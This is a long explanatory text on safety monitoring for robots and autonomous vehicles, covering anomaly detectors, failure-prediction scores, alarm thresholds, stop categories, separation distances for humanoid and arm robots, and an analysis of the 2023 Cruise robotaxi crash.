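A robot can check a rule such as "keep two metres away from people" directly, by measuring the distance to the nearest person with a laser scanner. The check fails if the scanner misses the person, but the rule's meaning is clear. Many newer robots run on models that are reliable mainly in situations similar to the examples they learned from. The matching rule would be "carry on only while the situation resembles the training data", but no sensor measures resemblance, so an engineer has to decide which features of a scene matter, how to calculate the difference between two scenes and how much difference to allow. A familiar street in unusual evening light may differ greatly from the training pictures and still be safe, while a street with a child's foot showing behind a parked van may look almost the same as an empty one.

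Monitors for such robots differ in what they check:

| Subject of the check | What the monitor compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A measured distance, speed or force with a fixed limit | Hazards for which nobody wrote a limit |
| The model's inputs | The present scene with recorded normal scenes | Dangers in scenes that look familiar |
| The model's uncertainty | Several actions the model might take, or the probabilities it gives them | Confident mistakes |
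| Task progress | What the robot has achieved with what it should have achieved by now | Harm done while the task is going well |

A robot's progress on a task is hard to check. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it away. The gripper can close without securing the cup, and the robot can complete all the washing movements but leave the cup dirty.

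### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

Some hazards break no physical limit. A delivery drone may be perfectly able to land on a roof that is on fire. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a monitor for such cases:

1. Before deployment, a small language model converts descriptions of normal scenes into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the descriptions are similar in meaning.
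2. In flight, an object detector describes each camera image in words, and the small model converts the description into an embedding. On the drone's own computer, this takes about 0.05 seconds.
3. The software compares the new embedding with the stored ones and raises an alarm if none is close enough.
4. A larger language model then receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It selects one or lets the drone carry on.
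5. Until the answer arrives, the planner keeps every fallback on the list within reach.

In the simplest version of step 3, the anomaly score for a new embedding e is

score = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|)

where the eᵢ are the stored embeddings. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score therefore depends on the most similar scene in the drone's records. It can go wrong when a danger resembles something ordinary. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a swarming flock of birds, which the software may treat as similar to a single flying bird unless its records cover enough other flying objects.

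Step 5 uses the same kind of condition as the branching planner described earlier. If the language model takes at most K time steps to respond, the paths to all the fallbacks share their first K steps, and each path must end somewhere the drone can stay indefinitely, such as on the ground. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while it waits.

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to respond. Their drone reached the landing area selected by the model in every flight. A planner that kept fallbacks available but flew on towards its goal while waiting succeeded in 23 per cent of flights, because the selected area was often out of reach by the time the answer came. A planner that began looking for a path only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15 per cent. The perfect score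 follows from the design, as long as the drone moves as its planner predicts and the answer arrives on time. The result doesn't show whether the model selected a good landing area.

The response times in the table come from the drone experiments. The researchers tested the quality of the choices separately, using written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. Some scenes were dangerous, and others, such as an aeroplane on a known flight path, were harmless.

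| Language model | Dangerous scenes caught | Harmless scenes treated as dangerous | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% | Not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | Not given |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

The most accurate option was too slow for the real drone, which planned only 10 seconds ahead, so Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. They timed 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95 per cent of them. No answer took longer than that in the flight tests. The guarantee doesn't cover a late answer, though, and they leave open whether the drone should then select a fallback automatically. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. Designers will still have to weigh a better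 answer against the time the drone must keep its fallbacks available while it waits.

On the real drone, the system landed normally among familiar clutter. It diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and hovered in a holding zone when both were occupied. A keyboard on the ground, which was not in the system's records, set off the alarm, and the drone slowed until the language model classed the keyboard as harmless. These flights show that the parts work together in real time, but they were too few to estimate an error rate.

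### Failure scores from inside a robot's model

A robot can also fail in an ordinary scene, for instance by failing to grip an object. This is common in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) reports that these models succeed at up to 80 or 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would be of little use, because these robots are meant to attempt new tasks.

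Gu and colleagues trained a small network on successful and failed runs. It takes the numbers in the last layer of the robot's model and outputs a failure score. They compared it with other monitors by measuring how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On simulated tasks not used in training, their network averaged 78 per cent. The best method based on distances between embeddings reached 74 per cent, as did one that checked whether successive plans agreed. Methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs scored only 54 to 62 per cent, so the model's apparent confidence was a poor predictor of success.

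Some rival methods ask the model for several possible actions and measure how much they differ. Generating ten actions made the models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, whereas the small network added less than a millisecond. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids collecting failed runs by combining a check for unfamiliar internal features with a check for erratic movement. The two checks cover different faults. For example, the movement check would miss a robot moving smoothly towards the wrong object.

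### Where to set the alarm

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way of setting one that limits false alarms. Suppose that a robot has completed 99 normal runs and its designer will accept false alarms in 5 per cent of normal runs. The designer notes the highest score in each run, sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and calculates

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

The threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next normal run takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the earlier scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

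This reasoning works for any score, however the values are distributed, but it needs at least 19 normal runs to support a 5 per cent limit. The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of runs the designer might have collected. With one set of 99, the true rate would typically lie between about 3 and 7 per cent. Gu and colleagues and *FailureSpot* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) both use a version with a threshold that changes during the run, because scores rise and fall even when nothing is wrong.

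The limit applies only to false alarms. A monitor that sounded at random in 5 per cent of runs would meet it but be useless. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore look for a threshold that, with high probability, keeps false alarms within a maximum rate and catches a minimum share of failures by the time they begin. Sometimes no threshold can do both, and the designer then knows that the monitor isn't good enough.

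Conformal prediction also assumes that future normal runs resemble the calibration runs. The monitor is there to notice when conditions have changed, but its false-alarm limit holds only if they haven't. Sinha and colleagues show how much false alarms can increase when conditions change, although they set their threshold at a simple percentile without a conformal guarantee. In a driving simulation, a detector that compared camera images directly gave false alarms in 5 per cent of normal scenes. When the researchers removed the routes with anomalies from its records, so that those roads were new to it, the rate rose to 57 per cent because the detector was reacting to unfamiliar scenery. For a detector that compared written descriptions, the rate rose from 5 to 19 per cent.

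One remedy is to vary the calibration runs deliberately. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects to the scene and reworded the instructions, then used the resulting runs to train and calibrate the monitor. With one model on a real robot arm, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. An alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73. This comparison is a little unfair because the monitor's score is an average that includes settings meant to give few alarms, but the method still needs much improvement. With the other model on the real arm, the improved monitor beat the constant alarm by 0.81 to 0.77.

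Podolinsky and colleagues report that their false-alarm target held on unseen tasks in 40 to 86 per cent of the tests for which they had certified a threshold, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but a limit that fails in about one test in seven at best is weak protection for someone standing next to the robot.

### Ten real anomalies in 10,000 runs

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare real anomalies are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs contain one, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of them:

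true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

share of alarms that are real: 9 / 509 ≈ 1.8 per cent

Gu and colleagues give a failure alarm a "nominal confidence" of 95 per cent when the permitted false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. In this example, the robot is less than 2 per cent likely to be failing when the alarm sounds, although a reader could easily take the "nominal confidence" to mean that it is 95 per cent likely.

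If a remote assistant spends two minutes on each of the 509 alarms, checking them all takes 17 hours, of which 18 minutes are spent on real anomalies. An assistant who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98 per cent of the time, so assistants learn to stop checking. If they dismissed half the alarms, the monitor and assistant together would catch four or five of the ten anomalies, although the monitor would still detect nine.

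Laboratory tests tend to hide this problem because failures are common in them. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task on their real robot. In such a balanced set, about 95 per cent of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct. As a robot improves and fails less often, a smaller share of the same monitor's alarms will be correct.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more anomalies. If the monitor in this example still caught nine anomalies, half its alarms would be real only if no more than about one normal run in 1,100 set off a false alarm. To set a threshold with that false-alarm rate by conformal prediction, a designer would need at least that many normal runs, and the score would have to separate normal runs from abnormal ones far better than current scores do.

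A second check can screen out some of the false alarms. If the error rates of GPT-4 reasoning step by step carried over to this example, the check would leave about 50 of the 500 false alarms and eight of the nine true ones. That might make the workload manageable, but the second check takes time, as did Uber's one-second delay before braking. The drone can wait because its planner has reserved the time, but a car approaching a pedestrian may not have enough.

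### Alarms that come too late

Gu and colleagues' comparison uses the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm raised after a robot drops a glass counts as much as one raised before. They report that their alarms could come early in simulation, perhaps before the failure. But in two examples from the real robot, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

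Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that training was part of the cause, because a monitor that learns from entire failed runs may mainly learn what a robot looks like after it has failed. They trained theirs only on the part before the failure, which improved early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30 per cent over the best earlier learned method. The monitor also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help a robot select a suitable fallback. However, their test accepts any alarm raised at or before the moment of failure, even one raised a tenth of a second before a glass falls, which is too late for any arm to respond.

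Fan and Kennedy (2025), in *Diffusion-SAFE*, studied late alarms in driving. Their monitor generates 15 predictions of what a human driver will do over the next three seconds. If the car leaves the track or hits an obstacle in more than half of them, the software gradually takes control from the driver.

The handovers that the monitor triggered succeeded 93 per cent of the time in simulation and 87 per cent of the time on a small real race car. Most of the failures in simulation came from late triggering. On sharp bends, the predicted risk crossed the threshold only when the car was already in a state the software could not recover from. The success rates cover only triggered handovers, so they leave out any danger that the monitor missed altogether.

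Delays made this worse on the real car. Measurements of its position and the driver's commands lagged by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Predicting the driver's actions took another 0.36 seconds on average and planning a safe path took 0.28. If those calculations ran one after the other, about 0.8 seconds passed before the car could respond. Lowering the threshold would give earlier alarms, but the system would also take control from more drivers who were about to steer round the bend safely.

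How the software takes over also matters. Fan and Kennedy compared their method with a weighted average of the driver's and the software's commands that gradually favoured the software. The averaging method succeeded in only 76 per cent of handovers. If the driver steers left round an obstacle and the software steers right, the average can send the car straight into it.

### Faults that disable both the monitor and the fallback

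A timely alarm is of little use if the fault that triggered it also disables the fallback. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that making one layer of a robot safer does not make the whole robot safe. A robot may misidentify an object at the start of a task and appear to work normally until it touches the object several steps later. They also say that methods for intervening when a model is uncertain are immature.

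In Gao and colleagues' example, the robot may have missed the cup because it used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chose an unsuitable grasp or moved too late. Trying again is a sensible fallback if it moved too late. But if it reuses a wrong position estimate, it will miss again and may knock the cup over.

The drone system's fast detector and its slower language model both rely on the same object detector to describe the scene, so both can miss an obstacle that the description leaves out, much as the Munich planner and its safety check can miss the same pedestrian. In the driving simulation, the best text-based detector was right 94 per cent of the time when Sinha and colleagues corrected the descriptions by hand, and 70 per cent when they used the object detector's own output. Part of the drop came from the object detector having been trained on real photographs, while the simulation's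 images were computer-generated.

The drone's fallback was to land in a second box, but the motion-capture system that tracked the drone had a blind spot above that box, at the height from which the drone descended. The drone lost part of its position tracking there and jumped upwards slightly before it landed. The jump did no harm.

Shared causes can make a monitor and its fallback much more likely to fail together. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million emergencies. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 20,000, or 50 times as often. Testing the monitor and the fallback separately would not reveal this difference.

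A monitor that reads a model's internal features can fail along with the model, because those features depend on the same cameras and processing as the robot's actions. If the model doesn't detect a hand in front of the gripper, its features may look just as they do in a successful run. A separate sensor with a simple distance limit could still detect the hand. It would not take the task into account and would sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, but it could work when the learned model had failed, provided it had its own power supply and means of stopping the arm.

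## Robots that stop when a person comes near, and robots that fall when switched off

A simple distance limit protects a person only if the robot can stop safely once someone crosses it. Most factory arms can, because they are bolted to the floor and have brakes in their joints. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which differ in whether and when they cut power. The definitions below follow the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, and the last column shows how the company uses each category.

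| Category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and each joint brakes as fast as it can | Off | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
| 1 | Robot brakes under control along its programmed path, then power goes off | Off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Robot brakes under control and holds its position | On | Protective stop |

Category 0 is the crudest stop, although it may sound like the safest. Because the joints brake separately, the arm can leave its programmed path before it comes to rest. The stop also wears the brakes, and Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, a page from another maker's manual, advises against using it unless it is unavoidable. Category 0 suits faults because a controlled stop depends on a controller that may have failed.

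Category 2 is the most convenient because the power stays on. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, this lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the switchgear. But a robot with power can still move, so the safety system has to keep monitoring it and trigger an immediate stop if it detects any movement inside the protected area.

### Who or what triggers the stop

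In a protective stop, a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or a laser scanner detects a person and automatically signals the robot to stop. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, from a manual by the robot maker ABB, describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards. This is because a person takes time to press the button. If a colleague needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and reach it, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. The button is more useful for hazards that the sensors are not designed to detect, such as smoke from a motor.

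### How far away the robot must stop

Speed and separation monitoring is the most direct way to apply a distance limit. The robot may move while people are nearby, but it must stop before anyone can reach it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, absorbed that specification.

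Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula. With constant speeds for the person and for the robot before it brakes, it becomes

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the robot takes to react, and t_s is the time it then takes to stop. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. The second is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and d_s is its stopping distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

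Suppose that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the constant speed used in the specification. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. The allowances add up to 0.2 metres:

person's travel: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 metres

robot's travel before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres

required distance: 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

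The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. Someone running towards the robot at 2.5 metres per second would cover 1.25 metres in the half-second it takes to stop, while the robot would move 0.3 metres towards them, so they would collide before it stopped. The protection therefore depends on an assumption about how fast people move, much as the Munich planner's does.

Faster robots need far more space between them and people. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate 2.9 metres for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second, even without the allowances. That arm reaches only 0.8 metres, so its protected area can extend into walkways where people pass without intending to approach the robot.

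### What needless stops cost

Stopping a robot whenever someone comes near can slow production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports how much two methods of protecting people around a robot's work table lengthened production, compared with running the robot without safety slowdowns. The first method stopped the robot whenever a 3D sensor detected anything within 0.2 metres of the table, a margin chosen to cover the calculated protective distance. This added 23 per cent to production time. The second adjusted the robot's speed to the situation and added an estimated 9 per cent. These figures come from the developers' own system, which they did not put through full safety certification.

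The formula shows that a slower robot needs less distance from people. If the robot in the earlier example slows to 0.5 metres per second and can brake at the same rate, it stops in 0.2 seconds over 0.05 metres, and the required distance falls from 1.3 metres to 0.78. It can then keep moving when a person is 0.8 metres away, which would have made it stop at full speed. OSHA adds that if safety depends on the lower speed, a separate safety function must check that the robot doesn't exceed it.

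Himmelsbach and colleagues describe a system by Palleschi and others that replans when the robot would otherwise have to slow down, looking for a less hazardous path. They also report that Scalera and others cut the time for a sorting task by 10 per cent with safety zones that grow and shrink with the speeds of the robot and the person.

They propose treating people and vehicles differently. A factory's driverless carts trigger the same stops as people, so they used thermal cameras to tell the two apart. For carts, they left out the part of the required distance that allows for a person walking towards the robot, which could cut that distance by more than half. They point out that mistaking a warm cart for a person only wastes time, but mistaking a person for a cart is dangerous. Their wide-angle camera could not distinguish a person from an empty room beyond 2 metres. If the robot treated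 that person as a cart, it would leave out the allowance for walking.

Designers can also fit the protected area to the way people use the cell. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes mapping where operators stand over time and using the map to balance the robot's speed against the size of the area. The software only makes a suggestion, which people review as part of the risk assessment. This review is important because past positions are poor evidence of where somebody might one day lean in, even though they are good evidence of how often the robot will stop.

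Stops also make production harder to schedule. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) identifies them as a major source of variation in work cycle times. OSHA warns that pressure to resume work quickly can lead people to skip safety steps or overlook a colleague's position. A robot that often stops needlessly adds to that pressure, so preventing these stops can improve both safety and productivity.

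### When the arm drops, releases or traps

Even a robot bolted to the floor can be dangerous when it loses power. OSHA notes that if a hydraulic line bursts or leaks, the arm can lose pressure and fall on a worker. Electric arms are now far more common and stop faster and more safely, but their brakes have to hold the weight of the arm and its load. A gripper that needs power or compressed air to stay closed will let go when the supply fails, which a designer can prevent by using a spring to keep it shut.

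A spring that holds a gripper closed can trap somebody's hand, because cutting the power no longer releases it. An arm can also trap a person against a fixed object. OSHA describes an accident in which a robot pinned a worker between the back of its arm and a post. Stopping an arm in that position prevents it from pushing further, but locked brakes can keep the person trapped. Rescuers need a way to release the brakes or move the arm by hand, and they need to know which way it will sag when they do. The right response therefore depends on what the robot is holding, but a power switch does the same thing in every case.

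### The humanoid that must keep balancing

Speed and separation monitoring treats a moving robot as hazardous and a stationary one as safe, as Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* explains. This assumption fails for a two-legged robot, which needs power to stand. If a humanoid 1.5 metres tall stops 1.3 metres from a person, as in the example, and then topples forwards, it can still hit them.

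Conventional machine safety assumes that a machine without power is passive and harmless, but a walking humanoid without power falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". The Siemens researchers built a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two stations. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell and a light curtain guarded the open side. If anyone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent a wireless command, and the robot was supposed to stop walking and stand balanced. It was also supposed to stand still if the radio link failed.

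Engineers can calculate how reliable most of this chain is. Ding and colleagues cite a conventional Siemens emergency stop in which the button and controller together would fail dangerously about once in 170 million hours. The last link in that system is a pair of switches that cut the power, but in the humanoid cell it is the software that keeps the robot upright. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, so the failure rate of the whole chain can't be calculated, and Ding and colleagues don't claim one.

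The stop command also goes to a program on the robot's onboard computer, which isn't safety-rated and runs the balancing software too. A fault in that computer could therefore disable the stop and the balancing at the same time.

It is unclear which stop category the robot's response belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken it to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off. If the power has to stay on, the stop looks more like category 2. According to *Stop Categories*, a reposted article on machine safety, the main standards don't allow category 2 for emergency stops, although a Canadian standard does.

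### Choosing a moment when the robot can stop

Standing still is also harder from some positions than from others. A humanoid in mid-stride has one foot on the ground and its weight moving forwards. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define how stoppable a state x is as

V(x) = probability that the robot reaches a stable stance in time, without a fall or forbidden collision on the way, if the stop begins in state x

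The stance has both feet on the floor and both arms raised beside the body. A neural network estimates V while the robot works. If the estimate falls below a threshold α, the robot stops before it reaches a position from which it could no longer stop.

To train the network, Sun and colleagues took states recorded on a real robot, started the stopping routine from each one in simulation and noted whether the routine succeeded. Most states were easy to stop from, so they ran further simulations mainly from those where the network predicted poorly. They then ran the monitor on a real G1.

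Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, acknowledge that the result is a probability. With α set at 0.99, the robot could keep working in a state from which one stop in 100 would fail, even if the network's estimates were perfect. A higher threshold would interrupt the work more often, a trade-off that other learned monitors also face. The monitor also covers only a known task in a known environment, and a hard shove could push the robot past the limit before a warning could help.

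A robot that waits for a better moment to stop needs a larger protected area around it. If it takes a full second to put its foot down and settle, a person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres in that time.

A robot that stays standing depends on its balancing software for as long as the stop lasts. Sitting or kneeling would avoid that, because a robot resting on the floor can lose power without falling far. But getting down takes longer, needs clear space and could trap someone's foot. A controlled fall is a last resort for a robot that can no longer stay up. Ding and colleagues cite research on falling with flexible joints or in ways that limit damage, but none of it provides a certified way to stop beside a person. To protect someone nearby, the robot would also need to know where they were and have enough control left to fall away from them.

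### A standard still in draft

Existing standards don't cover these robots. According to a proposal summarised by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft on which consultation had begun, well short of publication. DIN, the German standards body, says a German and European project to adopt it began in March 2026. Humanoid Liability estimates that it will be published in 2027.

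Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover its installation in a particular workplace. The draft applies only to places the public cannot freely enter. A humanoid in a shop or a home would come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, a revision of which is at the final-draft stage. Until ISO publishes the draft for non-public workplaces as a standard, a factory that wants humanoids near its staff has no agreed test of whether their stops are safe.

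### Permission to start again

When the sensor that stopped a robot clears, a person may still be in the area. A light curtain detects a person only while they are crossing it, so its beams are clear again once the person is standing next to the robot. In an accident described by OSHA, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot system was in automatic mode. Cleaning it made the sensor signal that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its programme and struck the worker.

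A robot can restart automatically if sensors continuously monitor the whole protected area. OSHA accepts an automatic restart after a category 2 stop when the system can verify that no worker remains inside. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) built such a system at NIST, the US standards institute, and described it in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*. Its laser scanners tracked people's positions and speeds, and it sent stop and restart commands based on the calculated distance between person and robot.

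Where the sensors cover only the entrance, a person has to check that nobody is inside. In the Siemens humanoid cell, the stop stays in force until an operator clears the intrusion or releases the emergency button, then confirms this on a control panel. This check depends on what the operator can see. Someone at a panel behind a conveyor may not see a colleague crouching beside the robot, and a person restarting a driverless car remotely has to rely on its cameras.

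Some robot arms let a user resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes this as an optional setting. The push shows that the user is ready, but other people may not be.

During repairs, the worker at risk should control the power. OSHA describes a case in which a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the robot's arm struck the worker's hand. Turning the power on should not have made the robot move. A lock on the switch, with the maintenance worker holding the key, would have kept the power off until that worker was clear.

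## The Cruise crash in San Francisco: a safety manoeuvre that caused further injury

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), because its software was trying to pull over and reach a minimal-risk condition. She survived with severe injuries.

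Cruise (2024) commissioned and published the main account, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent attached. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the published version blacks out much of the technical detail. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) recommends assuming that both documents show the company in the best possible light.

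### From the green light to the final stop

The taxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and then paused in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

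| Time from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| About −2 s | Taxi's software starts to lose track of her | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
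| 0 s | Taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 s | Taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | Taxi starts to pull over | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | Left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement | Moving |
| 5.8 s | Software notices that the wheel speeds don't match and starts to stop the car | Moving |
| 8.8 s | Taxi comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs | 0 |

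### Whether the first impact was avoidable

In a blog post published with the report, Cruise says that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent calculated that, to avoid her completely, the software would have had to command braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to react.

The taxi's cameras recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. If the software had treated that collision as a reason to brake, it would have had about 2.1 seconds to respond. It took only about half a second to respond once she was in the lane. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Exponent also estimates that a human driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night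 and more than a second to stop, so a person would probably have hit her too.

The software did not react because it could check other road users' predicted paths only for conflicts with its own. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the software's predictions for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. Cruise staff later described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that designers can easily foresee a car throwing a pedestrian into the next lane.

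He also criticises the taxi for speeding up earlier, while the woman was crossing its lane. It more than doubled its speed because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

### How a frontal collision became a "side impact"

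After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, and pulling over. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed.

For this purpose, the software sorted objects into two classes. One was for motor vehicles and other large objects, and the other was for people outside vehicles and anything the software couldn't identify. It last recognised the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but losing that label didn't affect its choice, because it still treated her as a person.

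The software got the woman's position wrong. To work out which side of the car had hit her, it used her last tracked position. By then she was so low and so close that the car hid most of her from its lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. They detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore selected an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

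The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have met this requirement by staying where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the taxi drove on to find a stopping place. Exponent identifies the mistaken side impact as the root cause of this movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a monitor looking for broken components would have found nothing wrong when the car began to pull over. But there was other evidence of a problem, because the front wheel had bumped over the woman and her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

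A check on the wheel speeds ended the dragging because it classified the mismatch as a problem with the car. Without it, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The check limited the harm only because the woman's body happened to cause the kind of mismatch it was designed to detect.

The error resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. Cruise's software had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds and recorded another car hitting her a few metres away, but it then chose its next move without accounting for where she had gone.

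### Stay still, pull over or ask someone

A system that chooses its minimal-risk manoeuvre according to the type of collision must identify that type after an impact that may have damaged or shifted its sensors. The person most at risk may be under the car, where the sensors can't detect them. If the system misidentifies the collision, it may choose a manoeuvre that would be sensible after a different crash.

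The options compare very differently in San Francisco and in, for example, a motorway lane after a glancing blow from another car:

| Option | In the Cruise crash | In a motorway lane with nobody near the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Leaves the woman trapped until rescuers lift the car; some risk that a driver hits it from behind at city speed | High risk of a severe rear-end crash |
| Pull over immediately | Drags her | Clears the lane, provided that the steering and sensors still work |
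| Wait for a remote assistant | Adds a delay of several seconds, in which a person might see what the software missed | Leaves the car exposed; a vehicle 200 metres behind at 30 metres per second arrives in under 7 seconds |

Ignoring the traffic risk of the move itself, staying still is the better choice when

p × D > q × R

where p is the probability that someone is under or against the car, D is the extra harm from moving if so, q is the probability that another vehicle hits the stationary car, and R is the harm that would cause. In San Francisco, p was close to 1 for anyone who had watched the previous three seconds, and the speed limit of 25 mph kept R fairly low. On a motorway, q and R can both be high. The software's mistake about where the woman was made p seem much smaller than it was.

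Waiting would have given a person the chance to correct that mistake. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped. By then the car was already pulling over. One of the staff later reported seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

A remote assistant can misjudge a crash too. Cruise's incident team first rated this one a minor collision, based on information from the remote staff, and took two hours to correct the rating. If an assistant had also thought the collision was minor while the car was waiting, they might have approved the pullover. Waiting for an assistant also helps only if one responds quickly.

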